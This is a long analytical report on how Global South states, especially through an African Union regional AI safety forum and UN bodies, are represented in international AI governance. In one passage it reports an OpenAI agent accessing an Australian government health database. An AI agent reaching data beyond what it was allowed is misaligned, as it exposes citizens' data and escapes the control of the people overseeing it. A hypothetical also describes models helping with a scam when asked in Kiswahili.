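# Regional AI safety forums and the representation of Global South countries in international AI governance

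## Who has a seat in international AI governance

International AI governance is the loose set of agreements, standards and institutions through which governments try to influence how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it across borders. It is new, and a few rich states founded most of it. Most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific have little part in it. One proposed remedy is a regional AI safety forum, which is a recurring meeting where the states of one region agree on policy and on what they will ask for together in larger negotiations. Such a forum may have a permanent secretariat.

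The developing countries of those regions are called the Global South, a political label that covers states with very little in common. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, sort them into types, and give the Pacific island states and the Caribbean nations as examples of one type. Stewart Gloster and Bawa (2024), in *The Global Majority AI Agenda*, prefer the term "Global Majority", on the grounds that the peoples concerned make up 85 percent of the world's population. The narrower term "lower-resource state" is often more useful than either. It means a state with too little money, staff or technical capacity to follow most international negotiations, which is true of many Global South countries but hardly of India or Brazil.

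A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI safety institutes, which some governments now call security institutes, are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. By 2024 Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had set up such an institute or an AI office, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). None of the report's examples is from Africa or Latin America.

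### Why countries that build no frontier models are still exposed

Governments whose companies build no frontier models still have reason to spend scarce diplomats on rules for those models, because the models reach their countries anyway. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A country without Australia's wealth and well-staffed government might not have noticed. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Gill added that many governments cannot test a model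 that somebody else has built.

National law is not much help either, because it stops at the border. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence observed that a developer that makes its model safer before release often has more influence over its later use than most countries acting alone. Podar, Baffour and colleagues add in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* that companies may move their riskier activities to wherever the rules are weakest. They compare this with the toxic waste that rich countries shipped to poor ones in the 1980s and 1990s, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. If anything, AI is harder to control than waste shipments, which customs officers can turn away.

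Some governments base their claim to a seat on what they contribute as well as what they risk. Workers in East Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia label much of the data that companies use to train AI, and Western AI companies depend heavily on Global Majority countries for the tantalum, cobalt and tungsten in their chips, as Stewart Gloster and Bawa point out. At the UN in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both linked their minerals to AI. This argument rests on fairness and bargaining power, and does not depend on whether frontier AI is dangerous.

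### The bodies, by who may join

Some international bodies are closed clubs that decide which countries can join. The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, can issue joint statements and voluntary codes, such as the principles for generative AI from its Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich, can adopt principles that governments promise to follow. Countries outside the OECD may also endorse its principles, but the members wrote them.

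The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Each summit's host government decides whom to invite, and the leaders who attend can sign declarations, which have no legal force.

In practice, networks of AI safety institutes are open to governments that have an institute or a similar body. Institute staff can agree on how to test a model, but they cannot stop a company from releasing it.

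All 193 United Nations member states have a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, which can pass non-binding resolutions. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but it has only fifteen members. Five of them are permanent members with a veto, and none of those five is an African state. On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, so even within the UN, some discussion of AI takes place in a body where most member states have no seat. At that meeting, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported.

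### Counting the members

The best-known measure of who belongs to what comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose report dates from September 2024. Its members picked seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 group of large economies, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
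- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations of the Bletchley summit (2023) and the Seoul summit (2024)

They then counted how many of the seven each UN member had joined. Seven countries had joined all seven, 118 had joined none, and 44 of the remaining 68 had joined only one or two. The countries that had joined none are heavily concentrated in certain regions.

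| UN regional group | States in the group | States in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 |

Only the G7 countries belong to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have belonged to all seven, because one of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers.

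The figure of 118 is a firmer finding, but a narrower one than people often assume. It counts the UN members that took no part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, all of which spanned regions and stood outside the UN. The Advisory Body left out initiatives confined to one region and the UN's own texts, among them UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It also did not count a country as part of an initiative merely because the African Union (AU), the organisation of Africa's 55 member states, or the European Union had joined. Stewart Gloster and Bawa therefore go too far when they write that 118 UN members have yet to participate in global AI governance. The gap is still serious, because governments wrote their first joint declarations on frontier AI safety in cross-regional initiatives outside the UN.

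Nobody appears to have repeated the count with the same seven initiatives. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) is more recent but reviews policy instruments, not memberships. A repeat would also miss later developments, such as the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration started with 88 signatories and had 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations* (2026). That total includes international organisations as well as countries. Even so, only 75 states had joined any of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, so a count that included the New Delhi declaration would almost certainly find fewer than 118 states that had joined none.

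China and the United States are also recruiting countries into rival groupings. In July 2026 China and its partners founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 members, ten of them African and twelve Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A month later it had 38. The United States leads a grouping called Pax Silica, whose declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate American AI Opportunity Statement. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the State Department had drafted, but not yet sent, a letter to those 35 countries containing the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". For a lower-resource state, joining some of these groupings may therefore mean losing a seat elsewhere.

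The groups concerned most directly with frontier safety have widened more slowly. In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched an appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with independent evaluation. Leaders and ministers from 20 states and the European Commission signed the text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Kenya and South Africa were the only African states among them, and no signer came from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. By 20 November, 32 states supported the appeal.

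### How quickly interest has grown

The gaps in membership are hard to explain by indifference, at least now. At the UN General Assembly's yearly debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to figures from the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, that Reuters reported in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). That was about two in three of the 194 speakers, and more delegations talked about AI than about climate change or human rights, as Rahman noted in Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026).

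According to Gill, 135 leaders voiced concerns about AI during the Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. These figures can't be combined with Rahman's into a single trend, because Rahman counted delegations that raised AI in the general debate, while Gill counted leaders who voiced concerns during the week as a whole. Rahman's starting year also slightly exaggerates the trend, since the 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, on either count, AI has gone from a subject that almost no government mentioned to one that most do.

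Global South governments do not share a single position on how AI should be governed. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements they made in the same week. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted rules that every state has had a chance to shape. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that slowing down must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina promised not to regulate AI in advance.

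### Four things "representation" can mean

The numbers so far count signatures and speeches, but governments that complain about representation usually want more than that. A country can be *present*, with an official in the room or its name under a text. It can *speak*, so that others hear its view before they decide. It can *set the agenda*, by putting a subject up for discussion or keeping one out. And it can *change the outcome*, meaning the final text or what governments and companies do afterwards.

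A country can have any of these without the next. At the Security Council meeting on AI, the Congolese foreign minister said that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. The speech was made in one of the most prominent forums there is, but it did not change who writes the standards.

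The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that the agendas of the major initiatives gave little room to subjects that matter most to certain regions, such as access to computing power, control over training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war. It took this as a sign of who had been missing. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports some change since then, with India and the AU actively shaping the results of the 2025 Paris summit, although a few countries still dominated agenda-setting and more than 100 had no meaningful voice.

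Hosting is probably the most direct way to set an agenda, and India's summit, the first of the series in the Global South, is the best test so far. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argues that the summit showed how the needs of poorer nations can be central to the discussion. Development and the digital divide did move up the agenda. But Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* reports that experts doubted whether the meeting or its declaration could alter the course of AI governance. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* is harsher and likens the summits to trade shows. However, it criticises the weak influence of groups that are neither governments nor companies, so it bears only indirectly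 on the influence of states.

Winning a vote may change little. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union. It is unclear whether the text will affect anything that American AI companies do, and their own government's opposition suggests it may not. Showing that a country changed an outcome also requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which is always partly a guess. People may count presence instead because it is much easier to measure.

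### Four positions and what divides them

Supporters of a standing regional forum, such as the one proposed for the African Union, want neighbouring states to meet every year and agree on a written common position to take into wider negotiations. Supporters of the United Nations would focus on bodies where every state already has a seat, above all the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. A third group would let small groups of capable states write the safety rules and bring in the others later. A fourth would start with capacity building, which means providing the training, money, computing power and institutions that a country needs to assess and govern AI itself, because a seat is of little use to a government that cannot judge the proposals under discussion.

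These positions can be combined. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal began with a small group, but its signers ask regional organisations to coordinate standards and UN members to explore a new international institution. They also want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The positions conflict mainly over money, officials' time and which should be pursued first.

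Forty-eight African states that speak through one representative should be harder to ignore than forty-eight that speak separately or not at all, but they first have to agree on a position. Kenya and South Africa endorsed mandatory testing the same week that Nigeria rejected "paranoia", and a text that all three could sign might be too vague to have any influence.

Whether a forum keeps meeting each year also matters. To do so, it needs a host, a budget and someone who remembers the previous year's decisions, and the states that would gain most from a forum are the least able to pay for one.

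The sharpest disagreement is over whether wide membership weakens safety rules. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for many separate centres of effort rather than one, because they can work in parallel and a failure at one does not stop the rest. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence accepted that selective groups are understandable at an early stage, but argued that they can defeat their own purpose, because a ban on some use of AI could be enforced only with worldwide support and monitoring. It also noted that any given AI system becomes cheaper over time, so a rule has to reach more countries, while the most advanced systems become more expensive, so few countries can build them.

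## The case for a standing regional forum: the African Union proposal

The most detailed plan for a regional AI safety forum comes from Africa. It began with the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the AU's Executive Council, a body of ministers from the member states, adopted in Accra in July 2024. Most of the strategy concerns the use of AI in farming, health, schools and business, but one line in its section on safety gives the AU Commission the task of hosting an "Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa".

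A year later, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) made a more ambitious proposal, a permanent forum of all 55 AU members. The white paper has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions, and the forum is the last item in its five-part plan. The other parts are a human-rights approach to AI policy, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, and an early-warning system for AI-generated disinformation with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.

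### Why act as a region

The white paper's argument starts from harms that African societies already face. According to Segun and colleagues, AI-altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories and worsened ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election. OpenAI banned accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to generate comments around Ghana's presidential election. Meta's automated moderation missed hate speech during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Kenya and Ghana have also built an industry on office and customer-service work for foreign firms, and AI agents can increasingly do that work. Segun and colleagues fear that if rich countries write the safety rules alone, the rules will deal with the technical behaviour of models and neglect harms like these.

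Segun and colleagues also worry about dependence. American and Chinese companies supply much of Africa's cloud computing, and less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers are on the continent, so African researchers struggle to run the large automated tests that safety institutes use on frontier models. Segun and colleagues connect this dependence with colonial rule and write that Africa "has every historical and policy reason to focus on sovereignty". They write that the same history produced the solidarity on which African states founded the AU, and they want the AU to coordinate national views so that those views have more influence abroad. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports that a public discussion of the white paper ended with a similar appeal for Africans to build their own institutions rather than wait for solutions imposed by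 the Global North.

African governments therefore have good reason to pay attention to AI safety, but it is less clear that they should do so at the continental level. Hate speech in Tigrinya is mainly a problem for Ethiopia and its neighbours, and the future of call centres matters far more to Kenya than to Chad. The stronger argument for a continental forum is that nearly all of the African Union's 55 member states are in a weak position when they deal alone with a large company or a large power.

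### How little governments were doing by 2023

The white paper's evidence of need comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries and is produced by the South African organisation where Segun, Adams and several of their co-authors work. The first edition covered 138 countries and 19 policy areas, and its researchers collected evidence from November 2021 to November 2023. IDRC, a Canadian public body that helped fund the index, reports in *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* that 15 organisations and 160 researchers worked on it.

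In each area, the researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, such as a law or strategy; government actions; and initiatives by non-state actors. Africa had the lowest average score of any region in "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". The researchers found at least one kind of evidence in 11 of the 41 African countries assessed (26.8 percent), and all three kinds only in Kenya.

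A country could be counted even if its government had done nothing, as long as a non-state group was active there. Kenya was counted partly because its digital masterplan mentions the need for a future AI strategy. The figure of 11 therefore probably overstates how much African governments had done by 2023.

The count is also old. Its evidence ends in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, before most governments anywhere had a policy on frontier AI. It therefore omits South Africa's 2024 draft AI policy framework and the AU strategy itself. The sample also leaves out fourteen AU members. The count is a useful baseline because it shows that African states had barely begun work on AI safety by late 2023, but it is not a reliable description of 2026.

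The index's second edition, covering 135 countries, came out in July 2026. Its main finding, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, is that laws, strategies and commitments are spreading faster than the institutions needed to enforce them. TechCabal reports that since the first edition, Global South countries have increased the number of responsible-AI topics in their national frameworks by 83 percent, compared with 35 percent in developed economies. However, most of the frameworks are non-binding, and a large percentage rise is easier from a low base. In Africa, 79.5 percent of the index's governance indicators have no legal framework behind them, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026).

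These figures cover responsible AI as a whole, so they can't replace the count of 11 in 41, which the Center does not seem to have updated. They may also slightly weaken the case for the forum, because if African governments are now producing policies faster than they can enforce them, a forum that mainly produced more documents would not help them enforce the ones they have.

### What the forum would do

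Segun and colleagues want the AU Commission to lead the forum, with a first mandate of at least ten years, so that policy stays consistent and officials remember what they agreed as the technology changes. They give it six functions:

1. **Exchange and shared standards.** Policymakers, regulators, researchers, security agencies and industry leaders would compare what they know and bring their standards into line.
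2. **A yearly report.** A "State of AI Safety and Security in Africa" would track new risks, incidents and gaps in governance.
3. **Model regulations.** The forum would write common policy frameworks and sample rules, which each government could adapt into national law.
4. **Collective bargaining.** African states would negotiate together with global technology companies for fair terms and better security safeguards.
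5. **Liaison.** The forum would work with Interpol, UN bodies and other regions' security organisations on cybercrime and other misuse of AI that crosses borders.
6. **Public dialogue.** Meetings with groups outside government would build trust, encourage responsible innovation and take up the social effects of AI in African settings.

The conference in the AU strategy is much more modest. It is supposed to build capacity, promote cooperation, and let participants exchange experience and discuss solutions. Companies would attend as partners. They would also take part in the white paper's forum, but there the same governments would bargain with some of them as a bloc.

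| | Conference in the AU strategy | Forum in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Yearly, under a strategy that runs from 2025 to 2030 | Permanent, with a first mandate of at least ten years |
| Regular written output | None specified | A yearly report |
| Role towards technology companies | Cooperation | Cooperation and collective bargaining |
| Common positions for global negotiations | Left to separate workshops | Not among the six functions |

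The last row matters most for representation. Segun and colleagues expect the forum to increase Africa's voice and bargaining power in global AI safety governance, but none of the six functions they give it is to settle what African states will ask for at the United Nations or at an AI summit. The African Union strategy proposes to do this outside its safety conference, through workshops to build common positions before major global events and a high-level coordination mechanism in which the Commission would bring together member states, AU organs and Africa's smaller regional blocs. Unless somebody connects the forum to these efforts, it could perform all six of the white paper's functions and African delegates could still go to Geneva without a common position.

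The two documents also differ on what "safety" means. The strategy defines safe and secure AI largely as AI that intruders cannot get into and that does not leak data, although it also lists wider threats, from disinformation to military AI that could escalate a conflict. The white paper lists risks ranging from deepfakes and terrorist propaganda to lost jobs, water use and electronic waste. An agenda that broad gives every government some reason to attend, but it also makes it harder for them to agree on one specific demand.

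### From national views to one mandate

Neither document explains step by step how a yearly meeting would produce a mandate, a text that sets out what negotiators should ask for and how far they may compromise. But the functions described in the white paper and the AU's existing procedures suggest a workable route. A hypothetical demand, used here to illustrate that route, is that no company may sell a general-purpose AI model in Africa until it has tested the model's safety in Swahili.

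The first step is to gather evidence. Suppose testers in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam found that several models refused to help with a mobile-money scam when asked in English, but helped when asked in Kiswahili. The forum would publish the result in its yearly report. The white paper's benchmarks in African languages would be useful here, since without something like them the delegates would have only anecdotes.

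Experts and Commission staff would then draft a demand that a company could meet and a regulator could check. They would have to specify which models it covers, which dangers the tests must include, who runs the tests and who sees the results. The first dispute would probably be over language, because Senegal and Angola have few Kiswahili speakers and would ask what they stood to gain. The drafters might therefore widen the text to cover one major language from each of the AU's five regions. That would win over more governments but would also make the demand more expensive for companies and easier for them to resist.

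Ministers would have to approve the text, because a recommendation from a forum of officials and experts does not commit any government. The Executive Council could approve it, as it did the AI strategy. Some ministers would probably want changes, particularly if their governments were trying to attract one of the companies concerned.

The next step is to turn the approved text into instructions for negotiators. "Test in African languages" is a goal, and negotiators need to know what they can trade for it. The instructions might be to ask for mandatory testing, settle for published results from voluntary tests, and refuse any wording that lets a company treat tests in English as sufficient. The same instructions could go to the African Group at the United Nations, the AU's own delegation in the G20, and Kenya, which was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes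 when the white paper was published. Kenyan officials in that network currently have no common African position to represent.

A year later, the negotiators would report back to the forum on what they won, which African governments departed from the text, and whether any company had changed its tests. Delegates could then drop the demand, refine it or take it to another venue. The best argument for the ten-year mandate is that learning from the result requires a second meeting, preferably with some of the same people, while a single conference could only manage the earlier steps once.

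The African Union already uses a similar procedure to coordinate its members on reparations for slavery and colonialism. Its *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026) record that in February 2026 the Assembly of heads of state approved conclusions from two expert committees and urged every member to support a draft resolution at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly also told the Commission to coordinate with the African Groups in New York, Geneva and Paris, and to report progress through the Executive Council. Reparations are an easier subject, though, since an African government gives up very little by demanding them, while a government that demands safety tests may delay the arrival of models that its own businesses want.

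### What the AU has done since 2024

The African Union strategy calls in one sentence for both the yearly safety conference and an expert group on AI, peace and security. The AU has set up the expert group. There is no readily traceable record that the conference has taken place, although the strategy's timetable has all its activities starting in 2025 or 2026.

Most of the activity has come through the AU's Peace and Security Council, a body of fifteen member states that deals with conflicts on the continent. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a research organisation in Addis Ababa, gives the history. In June 2024 the Council ordered a comprehensive study of AI's effects on peace, democracy and development, and asked for an advisory group to help propose ways of governing AI. The Commission set up the group in March 2025. That same month, ministers on the Council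 called for a Common African Position on AI and an African charter on its use. The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its plans, including the common position.

The Council's ministers returned to the subject on 16 April 2026, in an online session chaired by Ethiopia's foreign minister, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026). The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) endorses the central idea behind a regional forum, that African states should take part in global rule-making "through coordinated positions". The Council also asked the Commission to speed up the study and the common position, so both were still unfinished 22 months after the Council ordered the study. It is not clear whether the Council has received either text since.

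Several other paragraphs of the communiqué would give the AU part of what the white paper proposes. The Council asked for periodic reports on AI risks and governance, encouraged a network of national AI centres that could speak with "a common and influential African voice", and told the Commission to explore a continental centre of excellence. It also asked for faster work on an African fund for AI, mainly for infrastructure and start-ups. It did not mention the safety conference or the testing of frontier models. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) welcome the communiqué as the start of a more sober view of AI, but they want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, data centres' use of energy and water, job losses, and surveillance.

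They also warn that AU policy on AI could fragment because so many parts of the organisation have their own initiatives. The number of meetings already proposed supports this. Besides the strategy's safety conference and the white paper's forum, the Council asked the Commission in March 2025 to organise an "African forum" on AI for peace, security and governance. Amani Africa reports that in February 2026 the Assembly decided to establish an annual AI for Africa Conference, after a first one in Cape Town in September 2025. Even a rich organisation would find it hard to run four meetings on overlapping subjects every year, as the AU may have to do.

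The AI for Africa Conference has the strongest political backing because heads of state approved it. The quickest way to get a standing safety forum may be to give that conference a safety session and the right to send a draft to ministers, rather than to found another body. The strategy is due for review in 2027, which would be a convenient time to merge the plans. However, delegates at the conference might well give safety less attention than investment and start-ups.

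It is also uncertain whether a new yearly meeting would keep to its schedule. The AU planned a special summit on AIDS and other health problems for December 2025, but the Commission failed to convene it. The African Union decisions cite an "exceptionally congested AU calendar" and postpone the summit to 2027 at the latest. Still, the AU can clearly sustain a yearly meeting, at least when a partner organisation expects it to attend. Its Peace and Security Council and the European Union counterpart opened their ninth annual retreat in November 2026, with AI governance as one of four priorities (allAfrica, 2026).

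Research has moved faster than diplomacy. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the Center and the University of Cape Town have a multi-year grant, with Canadian and British support, to establish an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The hub could supply the evidence for a common position, but it has no authority to adopt one.

### Money, votes and binding force

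The white paper describes the forum as "well-resourced" but does not give a budget, say who would pay or explain how 55 governments would reach a decision. These are serious gaps in a plan that includes a yearly report, talks with some of the world's largest companies and regular contact with Interpol, all of which need permanent staff.

The voting rule is the easier gap to fill, because the forum could send its drafts to bodies that already have one. Under the AU's founding treaty, the Assembly and the Executive Council decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority, which is 37 of the 55 members. A government that dislikes a text can also let it pass and record its dissent, as Morocco did in February 2026 when it entered a reservation to the Assembly's endorsement of a declaration on colonial crimes. In principle, a common position on mandatory testing could be adopted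 despite Nigerian opposition, but it would carry less weight in negotiations without the support of Africa's most populous country.

No existing rule provides funding for the forum. A cheaper forum is possible and might be nearly as good for representation. A small secretariat could write the yearly report and the draft common position, and leave the liaison with Interpol and the public dialogue to others. However, this differs from the white paper's proposal, and the secretariat would still need funding.

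The other common objection is that AU recommendations do not bind anyone. The African Union strategy leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out with member states. Segun and colleagues say the strategy's success depends on whether governments are willing and able to turn its principles into policy and law. Binding agreements are possible but slow. The convention on cybersecurity and data protection that AU members adopted in Malabo in 2014 came into force only in 2023.

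How much this matters depends on what the forum is trying to do. It can publish a yearly report without any government's compliance. Model regulations need national governments and parliaments to act, but many could build on existing laws. According to the white paper, 36 African countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A common position requires less than model regulations do, because diplomats only have to keep to an agreed text during a negotiation, and no country has to change its laws first.

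The lack of binding force would mainly hurt bargaining with companies. In 2024 Microsoft and its partner G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya alone. A company facing a united African demand for Kiswahili testing could offer one or two governments a similar programme, and those governments could accept it and abandon the joint demand without any penalty from the AU. Collective bargaining is the white paper's most ambitious addition to the strategy's conference and the one the AU is least able to enforce.

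## The case for working through the United Nations

The African Union's members would still have to persuade the rest of the world to accept anything they agreed among themselves. Supporters of the United Nations therefore want governments to focus on the one organisation where every state already has a seat. Their most prominent member, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to United Nations in India's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

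Much of the argument is about fairness. A few companies in a few countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced AI systems. In the speech that opened the Geneva meeting in July, Guterres said that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Mottley has made the same complaint on behalf of small states. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, argues in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) that no country can deal with the technology alone and that the UN is the body to do it, but she also asks whether its member states will act.

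The rest of the argument is practical. Guterres argued in Geneva that if governments agree on how to test a system and who answers for the harm it does, the same protections will apply wherever the technology is used. If they do not, he argued, companies will face different rules in different countries, which will raise costs and protect nobody. *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that in September he warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety". Twenty careful governments could not prevent such a race on their own, because companies can move to other countries.

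A seat guarantees that a country can attend, and the country will probably get a turn to speak. Whether it can also set the agenda or change what happens afterwards is much less clear and depends on how the UN's new bodies work.

### How the Global Dialogue works

UN members promised in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus in 2025, in resolution 79/325. The dialogue covers only civilian AI.

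Two ambassadors to the UN run each round. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia ran the first. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to shift influence away from the usual Western governments. The ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a small Caribbean state, will run the next round. A country that small would not have as much influence over the agenda of a G7 meeting.

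The first round started in September 2025 with months of consultations on several continents. The organisers also received about 1,600 written contributions, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session. They grouped the subjects into four themes taken from the resolution. Governments could apply to co-chair a thematic discussion, but the United Nations asked them to nominate a minister or someone of similar rank. Companies, universities and civil society groups could also apply, and could attend once accredited. Speakers signed up in advance, and the points they raised went to López and Tammsaar for their summary.

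That 18-page summary, published in September 2026, is the main product of the first round. It describes four areas of "emerging convergence", which few governments would object to. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them. The first is that AI could help countries develop if they can build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits. The third is that governments and companies must protect human rights, especially those of children. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to meet.

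Regional views enter the Dialogue mostly through written submissions and speeches. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted experts across the continent before making its submission. It suggested that states use their internal consultations to put forward regional positions, which the Dialogue could then combine. It also asked the organisers to pay for travel, hold sessions in African cities, and report publicly on whose input had shaped the final decisions. These suggestions imply that the Dialogue had no reliable way to include the results of regional consultations in its outcome.

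The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Two co-chairs can write a summary by themselves, but governments will bargain over an agreed text, so a group that arrives with its own wording will have an advantage.

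### The Scientific Panel

The same resolution created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations invited candidates from all regions and disciplines to apply. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years, with no more than two from any one country. The United States and China can therefore hold at most four seats together.

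Ressa's co-chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The Panel wrote its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and published it on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. Guterres took three warnings from the report: AI systems increasingly act with little human oversight, a few companies and countries hold most of the power over them, and AI-generated lies can now be as persuasive as the truth. The Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, and it has begun publishing shorter briefs between Dialogues, including one on testing models in local languages.

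Members serve in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan scientist on the Panel does not represent Kenya's government, but the Panel does give regions a say in assessing the evidence. It may still be the most useful thing the UN has produced on AI for lower-resource states. A government without an AI safety institute can read an assessment that no company or foreign ministry wrote, without having to negotiate for it.

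### Who came to Geneva

Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part. The United Nations later counted delegations from 163 countries, so about thirty member states apparently did not send one. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also reports 163 countries, along with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations.

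Other accounts give higher figures. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, gives more than 170 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not come, or countries whose citizens attended without an official delegation. The figure of 163 is the safest because the organisers use it.

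At Bridgetown in November, Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the General Assembly had already passed resolutions on AI and African ministers had adopted the AU's strategy.

Guterres may have been thinking of something like the Advisory Body's count, in which 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent initiatives. Even then, the numbers would be surprising. If all 111 newcomers belonged to that group, only seven of its members missed the Geneva meeting, compared with 23 of the 75 countries with more experience. The UN's attendance figure can't settle the matter because it counts delegations, not their earlier participation.

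A weaker version of the claim holds. Even if all 75 countries that had joined at least one of the seven initiatives came to Geneva, more than 80 of the 163 delegations must have come from countries that had joined none. The UN has at least secured these countries' attendance, as its supporters said it would.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN jointly hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online. More than 250 took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. The expected guests included ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives, heads of AI safety institutes, members of the Scientific Panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Military AI was not on the agenda. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

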